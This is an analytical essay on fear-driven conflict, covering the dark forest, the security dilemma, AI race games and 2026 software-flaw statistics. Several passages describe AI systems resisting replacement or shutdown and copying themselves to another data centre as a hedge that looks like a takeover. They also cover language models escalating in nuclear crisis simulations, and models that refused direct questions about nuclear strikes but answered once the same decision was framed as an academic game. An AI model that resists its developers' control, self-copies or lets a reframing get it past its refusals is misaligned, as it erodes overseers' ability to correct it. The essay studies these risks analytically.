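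In Liu's universe, talk is useless because a hostile civilization can send the same message as a peaceful one. But hostile and peaceful governments also send the same message in Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, and talk still prevents most arms races. So Liu's premise doesn't establish his conclusion. He could defend it on other grounds, because the equilibrium requires a shared understanding of what "Hawk" means, time for both messages to arrive before anyone acts, and a small gain from striking first (*μ*). Baliga and Sjöström concede that when this gain is large, the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma, where talk achieves nothing.

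They also show only that talk can work. There is always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear. Another has the same three groups but produces peace only about half the time when *μ* is very small. The model doesn't explain how two frightened governments would settle on the more peaceful equilibrium.

### Provocateurs and leaks

Messages can also make things worse, particularly when they come from a third party. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), add an extremist who knows how hawkish country A's leader is and can make a public statement before the two leaders choose. The statement can do harm even though it proves nothing, the extremist loses nothing by making it, and everybody knows what the extremist wants.

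In a stag hunt, a hawkish extremist can still start a fight. The extremist provokes only when A's leader is a weak moderate, who would otherwise hold back but will turn aggressive if B seems likely to. The provocation leads B's leader to expect aggression from A and become aggressive in response. A's leader foresees this and becomes aggressive too. The paper's examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 and the attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001 by militants with backing from Pakistani intelligence.

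The extremist makes both sides more aggressive whether or not he speaks. If he stays silent, B's leader learns that A's leader is not a weak moderate, and the remaining possibilities are more hawkish on average. Even the most hawkish leaders in A would be better off without the extremist, because they too prefer a peaceful opponent.

In a game of chicken, a pacifist has influence but the hawkish extremist does not. A peace rally in A makes B bolder, so A's leader backs down. In the other game, the same kind of public message raises the risk of war.

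*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models meetings that continue across generations. Each meeting is a stag hunt between an older person from one group and a younger person from the other. Some groups are permanently hostile. Each person remembers only whether the opponent they met when young seemed to attack, and that memory is wrong with probability *ε*. Before the two act, the older person can give up some payoff to send a private message of reassurance.

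Reassurance makes new conflicts less common, but only if it requires a large enough sacrifice. When the sacrifice is small, an old player who has made it attacks anyway. Private messages don't shorten a conflict between two peaceful groups once it has begun. The conflict ends only when a young player mistakes an attack for restraint and still believes this when old. If one observation in ten is wrong, the average conflict lasts ten periods.

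The results change if the message has any chance of leaking. At the same parameter values, a leaked reassurance can lead every later generation to hold back if peace follows it, or to attack if fighting follows. Which outcome occurs depends on how later players treat the public record, and the model allows them to treat a single leak as decisive without explaining why they would. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend private channels unless the public can be relied on to respond to one visible success with further restraint.

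### From governments to civilizations

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, applied the trap to contact with aliens by challenging the assumption that the two sides can talk. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from their use in a shared setting. People can learn a wholly unknown language only by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do. Two civilizations exchanging radio signals across light-years can't do that. Each would therefore have to choose in ignorance, and fear would push both towards attacking, the risk-dominant choice. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated risk to human survival and that even spreading knowledge of where aliens live would be dangerous.

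This gives Liu a better reason than distance for the failure of talk, but it depends heavily on the parties having no common setting. Jebari later argued the other side with a different co-author, Asker, in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024). They point out that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen. The game would then have more than two players, and something about the wider population may be keeping civilizations from attacking each other.

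*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates the case with two civilizations. Each civilization's technology level rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. At each step one of them, picked at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilization within range always destroys it. The victim's payoff for being destroyed is −1. The attacker loses nothing by attacking if it is what the authors call "selfish", or 0.1 if it has a mild moral reluctance to kill.

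The civilizations also differ in how deeply they reason. At level 1, a civilization assumes that its rival acts at random. At level 2, it assumes that its rival reasons at level 1. The main experiments put a strong civilization next to a weak one that may soon overtake it and ask what the strong one does:

| Strong civilization | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | always attacks | always attacks |
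| Mildly benevolent, knows its rival is too | attacks more often the surer it is of being overtaken | never attacks |
| Mildly benevolent, thinks its rival may be selfish | not tested | attacks in up to about 23% of runs |

Deeper reasoning by itself reduced attacks, despite the paper's title. A level-1 civilization fears a neighbour that is growing stronger because it expects the neighbour to attack at random once it is strong. A level-2 civilization realizes that a mildly benevolent neighbour would gain nothing from attacking, so it leaves the neighbour alone. Attacks returned only when Kuusela and Roy gave each civilization even odds that the other was selfish.

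Even then, the strong civilization attacked mainly when it was fairly sure of being overtaken. It attacked 14 to 23 per cent of the time when it put the chance of this above three quarters, and never when it put the chance below a half. The margins of error are slightly under 25 percentage points either way, so the data show that some attacks occurred but give little idea of how many. The effect on the weaker civilization was clearer, with hiding in 31 to 50 per cent of runs, up from at most 8 per cent.

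The strong civilization attacks because it fears a future threat, which is usually called a preventive attack, though the authors call it pre-emptive. The model also leaves out much that would make an attacker hesitate. In it, strikes arrive instantly and never fail against a weaker target, nobody else is watching, and the two sides know each other's location but can't communicate. The selfish civilizations are also a poor test of fear, because attacking has no downside for them, so even the slightest future danger is reason enough to do it.

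### People and language models with a button to press

Real people sometimes attack out of fear alone. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi tested this with a laboratory game in *Preemptive strike* (2013). In a typical version, two players start with 500 yen each and can press a button to attack the other. Attacking costs the attacker 100 yen and the victim 400. If both press, only the faster player's attack counts. If neither presses, both keep their money.

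The only benefit of pressing first is avoiding an attack. If both players are equally likely to be faster, a player who cares only about money should press when the other is more than 40 per cent likely to press. If the other is as likely to press as not, pressing is worth 325 yen on average and waiting is worth 300, so attack is risk-dominant. A significant proportion of the participants pressed, though neither side had any incentive to attack apart from fear.

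*Intergroup Biases* repeated the exercise with 176 people to separate fear from spite, and it was fear that led to attacks.

The full study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), divided the players into two groups on trivial grounds. Players attacked members of their own group as often as members of the other, as Simunovic and colleagues had also found. So the fear doesn't depend on seeing the opponent as an outsider.

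These experiments support the psychological part of the trap. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is outside the lab, since the players risk only the price of a lunch, can't talk and never meet again. Giving players a button whose only function is to hurt somebody may also prompt them to consider attacking.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and signalled intentions they didn't mean to follow. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance, and crises escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure.

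That pattern resembles a stag hunt more than chicken, because a frightening opponent made the models more aggressive. But it is hard to tell how much of the aggression came from fear. In one of Payne's scenarios, which concerns the fear of a first strike, the models are told that striking first wins, so a model that strikes may just be following the briefing. The three models are also no longer the most capable, and a model playing a president in a story may behave differently from one that controls something real.

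*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows that a model's reluctance to engage with a nuclear decision can depend on how somebody describes the situation. Nine models played Alpha, a country in a dispute with Beta over a resource called oranium. Each side chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a nuclear launch. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. The experiment does not test the Hobbesian trap, because only Alpha has nuclear weapons and a launch wins the game outright.

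### Would AI agents have the right types and costs?

AI agents could fall into the trap only if what each one would lose by attacking is hidden from the others, varies between agents and is sometimes close to zero. This seems quite likely. An agent that cuts off a competitor's access to a service or floods it with requests loses no soldiers and faces no election. The main restraints on it are its training, its instructions and the chance that its owner gets into trouble. Two agents built on the same model may have very different instructions, and neither can normally see the other's. Testing a copy of the rival's model would help, but wouldn't reveal what instructions the rival's owner had given it.

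Shared origins make the agents' types less independent than Baliga and Sjöström assume. Exact copies should have little trouble keeping the peace if they have identical instructions and this is common knowledge. Near-copies are harder to judge, because uncertainty can force everyone into the same action either when types vary widely and independently or when types are closely correlated and each side sees the situation slightly imprecisely. Near-copies might therefore avoid the contagion from a few hostile types but still end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

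I doubt

 that my rival will hold back: that thought leads to an attack only if the thinker has something to lose. This is the weakest part of the case for AI agents. An owner can restart a purchasing agent from a stored copy, and the agent may not mind being switched off. If the loss from being attacked is smaller than the gain from attacking a passive rival, the game is no longer a stag hunt, and fear makes an agent back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find in a bargaining model that aggression breeds aggression when conflict is cheap and the advantage of moving first is large, and otherwise deters it. Agents that guard something their owners can't replace, in a setting where the faster agent wins, fit the trap best.

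Such agents could at least talk to each other, since models trained on human text share a language and their messages arrive in milliseconds. The translation problem that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis raise for aliens therefore doesn't apply. But the three-way equilibrium holds only if fairly tough agents are willing to say "Hawk". If developers train every agent to sound friendly, "Dove" carries no information and the contagion can start again.

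Governments competing over AI have the private, idiosyncratic costs that the 2004 model describes, but the model's assumption that *μ* is small is doubtful in their case. A government that expects a lasting advantage from being the only one with a very capable system would build it even if it were sure that its rival wouldn't. It would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance from the rival would not change its decision.

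The Hobbesian trap applies to humans and AI systems only when developers would leave a system alone if they trusted it, and the system would accept their control if it expected to be left alone. But developers routinely retrain and replace even harmless models, and the models can read about this. A system that objected to being replaced would expect it however peacefully it behaved, so it would have a motive to resist even without a spiral of mutual fear.

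## The security dilemma: defensive arms that alarm a rival

In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, fear starts with a few governments that would arm whatever their rivals did. A security dilemma can arise without such governments, because arms bought for protection can usually also be used to attack.

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. He described how groups without a common authority gather power to be safe from one another, and how this process has no natural end. Herz thought it made little difference whether people were peaceful or aggressive by nature, because the problem was their situation.

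The British historian Herbert Butterfield, writing at about the same time, focused more on what each side fails to see. A government that knows it means no harm finds it hard to believe that anyone is really afraid of it, so when its neighbour arms, it concludes the neighbour must have hostile aims. Butterfield thought a great war could begin this way between two powers that were both desperate to avoid one.

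Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty. They compared it to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was proof that the Soviets were planning aggression. But a government can also be too ready to see fear in a rival. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances that a fairer settlement would satisfy.

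Householders can bar their windows without frightening the neighbours, but Britain could not protect its shipping without threatening other countries. A navy strong enough to keep the sea lanes open could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He had a point, but the British navy could already stop Germany's trade and cut off its colonies.

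Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, whereas Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both did, they would spend a good deal of money without changing their relative positions. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

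### What makes the dilemma better or worse

States survive in such a world partly because they are hard to destroy. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A state that can survive being cheated or attacked can wait and see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most disturbances on the Continent until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

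The first of Jervis's two variables is the offence-defence balance. He splits it into two questions, and the one that matters most for arms races is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose it must spend 60 cents. If state A adds $100 million, state B can restore its safety with $60 million, A responds with $36 million, and the additions shrink until A has spent about $156 million and B about $94 million. If it must spend $1.20, each response is larger than the last and the race has no stopping point.

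The other question is whether, with the forces that already exist, it is better to attack or to wait. The two can have different answers. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships, but when war came in 1914 their navies prepared to defend themselves, because mines, submarines and coastal guns made an attack on a fleet in port hopeless. (Measuring the balance is a difficult subject in itself.)

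Jervis's second variable is whether other states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. A purely defensive weapon keeps an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. Fortresses and fixed guns come close, as does the broad gauge of Russia's railways, which would have slowed an army crossing the border in either direction. Few weapons are so easy to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

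When states can tell an offensive military posture from a defensive one, peaceful states can recognize each other, get some warning when a neighbour starts buying weapons of attack, and agree to ban those weapons. Jervis thinks that being able to tell the two postures apart nearly eliminates the security dilemma, while an advantage for the defence only makes it less severe.

### Four worlds

The two variables give four combinations:

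| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | World 1: arms races, and crises that turn into wars | World 2: a milder dilemma that careful governments can manage |
| Postures look different | World 3: little or no dilemma, but aggression may succeed | World 4: safe on both counts |

Europe before 1914 is the closest match to World 1. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded most leaders that attacking worked, and each army believed that whoever moved first would gain a decisive lead. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks that Europe would have been in World 4 if its leaders had understood their own weapons. So a state's behaviour depends on which world its leaders believe they are in.

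Jervis thinks World 2 fits most of history. Fortifications help the defender, but the troops and mobile guns behind them can also attack. Britain and France between the wars are a reasonable example. They expected any new war to be another stalemate, so they were relaxed about German arms. This would have worked well if Germany had been satisfied with the status quo, but it was not.

Jervis offers only a hypothetical case for World 3, in which both superpowers keep their nuclear missiles on submarines and become very good at finding submarines. Italy in the 1490s is a rough historical match. The French king's mobile siege guns could break medieval walls in days or hours. Anyone could see that a city with walls and no siege guns was not a threat, but its walls did not make it safe.

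The Washington naval agreements of 1922 brought Japan and the United States close to World 4 for a time. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands apart from Hawaii. This left the Japanese fleet too small to win far from home, and an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases. A Japanese diplomat described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

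### Is a chain of suspicion a security dilemma?

In *Why Western Strategists Should Continue Reading Liu Cixin’s The Dark Forest* (2026), an essay for E-International Relations, Herrington lists "chains of suspicion (read security dilemmas)" among Liu's premises, treating the two as the same thing. Zhang similarly reads Liu's cosmic sociology as an interstellar version of neorealism, the school of international relations that starts from states' need to survive and their uncertainty about each other.

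The security dilemma resembles Liu's chains of suspicion. In both, there is no common authority, no party can see another's intentions, and peaceful parties may harm each other out of fear. Jervis writes that a state that is easy to destroy may have reason to "attack at the slightest provocation", which makes it somewhat like Liu's hunter. International politics would be much more like the novel if a single blow could destroy any state.

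But a chain of suspicion and a security dilemma can each exist without the other. Schelling's homeowner and burglar are in a chain of suspicion, but neither is acquiring weapons because both already have guns. Conversely, a state can be certain that its neighbour's present government is peaceful and trusts it in return, and still arm against whoever governs the neighbour in twenty years. Its arms may then alarm the neighbour, although neither side doubts what the other believes today.

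The threat in a security dilemma also comes in degrees. A new battleship makes the neighbour somewhat less safe, the neighbour can respond with a smaller build-up of coastal guns, and both can build less the next year. Britain and Germany alarmed each other for more than a decade before they fought. In Liu's forest, by contrast, a civilization either destroys another it has found or leaves it alive, and after a strike the survivors have no relationship to repair.

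Governments can use this time to reassure each other. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in 1962, he told Kennedy that "we are of sound mind and understand perfectly well" that a Soviet attack could not succeed. The United States therefore had no reason to strike first in self-defence. Khrushchev was trying to reverse the chain of suspicion by removing an American fear that might itself have caused a war. Jervis also recommends inspections, and dividing a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Andrew Kydd has since modelled how states that only want security can convince each other that this is all they want.

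Herrington's equation could therefore lead a strategist into a serious mistake. Herrington credits Liu with turning the security dilemma from part of a theory into a universal law, but most of Jervis's article explains why the dilemma's strength varies and what governments can do to weaken it. Anyone who learned about security dilemmas from the novel would expect reassurance to always fail.

### Liu's universe among the four worlds

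In Liu's universe, a civilization that a stranger has located seems to be in Jervis's World 1. One shot can destroy a star, defence is extremely difficult, and light-years of distance hide any difference between a peaceful neighbour's weapons and an aggressor's. But Jervis expected World 1 to have arms races, alliances formed well in advance, and states that grow and shrink rapidly, all of which should make it noisy, while Liu's universe is almost silent.

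Hiding accounts for the difference. Staying silent taklittle effort and threatens nobody, and for as long as it works, defending is easier than attacking. Hidden civilizations resemble missile submarines in that respect, but they don't deter anyone, because deterrence depends on rivals knowing that something could retaliate, as governments know about each other's submarines. A hidden civilization also can't show that its posture is peaceful without revealing its position.

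Liu himself supplies an exception in the third novel, *Death's End*. A civilization can slow light around its own star so much that nothing inside can ever leave, which proves to any observer that it is harmless. This posture is purely defensive and visible to everyone, so it belongs in the bottom row of Jervis's table. If the method were easy and well known, peaceful civilizations would have an alternative to both hiding and attacking.

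### Can anyone tell a defensive AI system from an offensive one?

A general-purpose model fails Jervis's test because it can serve both defence and attack. If it can find a flaw in a power company's software, it can help the company fix the flaw or help an intruder exploit it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI can both improve and undermine cybersecurity. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. A government therefore struggles to judge both how strong its rival is and what that strength is for.

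A government can't learn much about a rival's intentions from the rival's construction projects. Jervis observed that a new transport route alarmed other states most when it had no commercial value, because the only remaining explanation was military. Data centres have enormous commercial value, so peaceful and aggressive governments alike have strong reason to want them.

The preparations around the models are easier to classify as defensive or offensive than the models themselves. Backup power, hardened networks and vaccine stocks protect a country without helping it invade another. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean AI that can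 do most cognitive work as well as people. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience is the safest part of either plan, because a rival may see tools for countering its forces as tools for disarming it.

Between nuclear-armed rivals, some apparently defensive uses of AI are the most alarming. When each side relies on its ability to retaliate for its safety, missile defences that protect one side's cities threaten the other, so Jervis classed them as offensive. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile, or could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those directed by a superintelligence.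 A government that accepted his argument might still be nervous about a rival's attempts to develop these capabilities.

So the rivalry over AI belongs in the top row of the table, in World 1 or World 2. Which one it resembles depends partly on facts nobody has yet and partly on what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that takes this literally will act as if it were in World 1. European leaders in 1914 were just as confident that the offensive had the advantage.

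Rendall and colleagues also see a security dilemma between people and an AI system with goals of its own. People might fear that the system was about to gain the upper hand, while the system might expect them to shut it down. Each side's protective measures could again look like preparations for an attack. Developers might install an off switch for safety, but a system that wanted to keep running would see it as a weapon. If the system copied itself to another data centre as insurance, the developers would struggle to tell this from the start of a takeover.

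### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Trust could stop the AI race between the United States and China if the race is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model, built for the American research organization RAND, that can produce either game.

Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances, but a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of a rushed system.

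Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and costs it *c*. When *g* is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, then *g* is 2.4, and one country's payoffs for two levels of danger are:

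| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay cautious | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |

In the left-hand column, a country gains by accelerating whether or not its rival does. In the right-hand column, it prefers to stay cautious if its rival does, but mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries bear the danger anyway, and joining in recovers 2.4 of the expected prize. So in this model, no danger is large enough to make a country stay cautious when its rival accelerates.

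As in the earlier games, these payoffs imply a threshold. A country should accelerate if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is above 1 − *g*/*c*, which is 40 per cent in the right-hand column. Mutual caution is risk-dominant only if *c* is more than twice *g*. If the danger *c* is greater than the racing gain *g* but less than twice as large, mutual restraint is possible, but two governments that each give even odds that the other will accelerate would still race.

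The payoff from losing the race affects the result as much as the payoff from winning it. If resilience, or a share in the benefits of the winner's technology, raised *B* from 2 to 7, *g* would fall to 0.9 and even the left-hand case would become a stag hunt. This is Jervis's point about vulnerability, and it means that Frelinger and Mueller's advice is useful for more than surviving a disaster.

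Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which the countries earn interim profits each round until AGI arrives. If the countries must stick to one pace throughout, the left-hand case can support mutual caution only when caution earns more per round than accelerating alone. The required difference is only about 0.07 per round if AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but 1.4 if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint is therefore easiest to arrange while AGI still seems far away, which is also when governments are least likely to take the danger seriously.

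Not everyone accepts that speed is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If *c* were zero, both countries would still race in this model, but they would lose nothing by doing so.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about restraint. They model two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause and put safety first. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C* for both sides, where *C* may be much greater than 1. The model also includes the leader's head start, how much the winner gains over the loser, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

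A simplified version shows how the answer changes with *C*. In it, two equal states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. A state that pauses has a one-in-five chance of beating one that races, and catastrophe is possible only if the winner raced.

- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.68 − 0.12*C*, so pausing is better when *C* is above 1.5.
- If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.12*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*, so pausing is better when *C* is above 7.5.

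Below 1.5 both states race. Between 1.5 and 7.5 they are in a stag hunt. Above 7.5 each pauses whatever the other does, a result that Abraham and colleagues' model can't produce. In their model a second racer adds nothing to the danger, while here it reduces a careful state's chance of winning. So one of the main disagreements between the two approaches is whether joining a race makes catastrophe more likely. Joining plausibly raises the risk of misuse or war between the powers. It is less clear that it raises the risk of a loss of control if the rival is sure to build a dangerous system anyway.

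In Roussel and colleagues' full model, the leader may also pause out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to catch up. Racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favours a pause, as does a smaller prize for winning. The authors accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but cite expert warnings, government actions and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly see the danger. Polls are weak evidence about *C*, though, because it depends on how the two governments weigh catastrophe against losing to each other.

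Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, starts from a more pessimistic game. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, which implies that each country gains more by sabotaging a cooperative rival than by sharing in the growth. "Wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Although Root and Abraham and colleagues disagree about whether repeated play helps, both find that a large enough shared danger can get countries out of the prisoner's dilemma.

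Rendall and colleagues put more weight on what the rival is doing. They argue that an AI race could leave the United States overtaken, at war, or, like everyone else, subject to machines that nobody controls. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That is a strong argument for American restraint in the right-hand column above, because an American sprint could raise China's estimate of the danger of being left behind above its threshold. It makes no difference in the left-hand column, where the United States would gain by racing even if China did not.

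The two governments may be in different columns. Suppose Washington puts *c* at 4 and Beijing puts it at 1, or the other way round. The government with the lower estimate accelerates whatever its rival does, and the rival, knowing this, accelerates too. One government's complacency is enough to start a race that the other would have avoided. A government with good evidence of the danger therefore has good reason to share it with its rival, although the rival might suspect a trick to slow it down.

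## What a first strike gains: offence, defence, retaliation and witnesses

In *Death's End*, a low-ranking alien destroys the solar system as a routine chore. The weapon uses very little of his people's resources, it can't miss, humanity never learns who sent it, and nobody strikes back. The case for attacking first is strongest when a strike has all four of these properties, but few real attacks do.

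Low losses for the attacker matter mainly when the target is weak, as Ou's simulation showed. In AI conflicts these losses vary widely. A government that bombs a rival's data centre risks a war, but it risks less by sabotaging the centre through software. Switching off an AI system deprives its developer of revenue and its users of a service, and these losses grow as more of the economy depends on the system. An AI agent that attacks another may lose almost nothing if nobody finds out.

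### What the offence-defence balance measures

An attack's success depends partly on the offence-defence balance, and strategists have argued for decades about how to measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. If $3 million of attacking forces can just overcome $1 million of defending forces, the balance is three to one. Another common measure is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources.

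Neither measure captures the advantage of moving first. Jervis counted this advantage as part of the offence-defence balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann wanted to treat it separately, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree with them in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). Fear of a surprise attack depends mostly on this advantage, which can be large even between countries with well-defended borders if each keeps its whole air force on one runway. According to the Game Theory 101 course notes *Preemptive War*, such advantages rarely outweigh the losses from fighting, so purely preemptive wars should be rare.

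Critics object that scholars have never agreed on a definition of the offence-defence balance and that nobody can measure it. It is hard to measure partly because results depend on skill and organization as well as weapons. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but Germany won in six weeks, largely because it concentrated its tanks and coordinated them by radio. The political scientist Rebecca Slayton has made a similar point about cyber conflict. She estimated that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, very probably cost the attackers much more than the defenders, although people often cite it as proof that attack is easy. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether any meaningful balance exists that affects how likely and how severe wars are.

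Even a perfect measure of the offence-defence balance would not directly show how dangerous a situation is. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is strong, because modest forces are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy arms and the wars that still happen are large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive, though for Liu's civilizations a quick war means extinction.

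### How the balance changes with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the total of the two sides' spending matters as well as the ratio, though people often discuss only the ratio. For example, an attacker can walk round a wall that covers half a border, but a wall along the whole border may stop him. So if both sides double their spending, the defender can gain much more than the attacker.

They apply this to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, each side finds them at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender spends *D*, neither of them more than *N*, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

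*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The middle column below gives the result for ten flaws and equal effort. The right-hand column gives the result without Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that a defender fixes every flaw it finds.

| Effort by each side | Attacker's usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
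| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the middle column, the two sides at first find mostly different flaws, so the attacker's stock grows. It shrinks later because the defender has found nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of invasions, where the defender can eventually fill the whole front with troops. They doubt that this pattern holds for missile defence. If each interceptor stops its missile four times in five, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. The interceptors would probably get in each other's way before there were enough of them to block every missile.

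The values in the right-hand column never fall. When defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, more discovery by both sides never reduces the attacker's stock of flaws.

In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that better automated tools for finding software flaws might help attackers first, but would help defenders in the long run if the tools found flaws faster than developers created new ones. They added that highly optimized tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner.

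### Software flaws in 2026

AI has since greatly increased the discovery of software flaws. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly disclosed flaws for the year by 13 November 2026, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

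Repair is slower. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a language model can write a plausible report of a flaw in seconds, but a human expert may spend hours or days checking it before finding that it is wrong. This delay makes the right-hand column of the table more realistic than the middle one.

Yet attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck, in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of the year. That was 1.4 per cent of the number published, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier, and the share was still about 1.4 per cent in November. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools, roughly the same rate. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", according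 to The Next Web.

If attackers exploit a steady share of flaws while the total grows, the number they exploit grows too. At 1.4 per cent of 100,222 flaws, they would eventually have about 1,400 openings, and an intruder may need only one. In VulnCheck's data, the number of exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent over the previous six months. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google figures showing that exploitation grew by almost 100 per cent. The two companies may be counting different things over different periods.

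The share also depends on how many flaws attackers choose to use, so it is weak evidence of how likely a determined attack is to succeed. And patching can't help against a flaw nobody has reported. Garrity (2026) found that attackers were already using 23 per cent of the exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were published.

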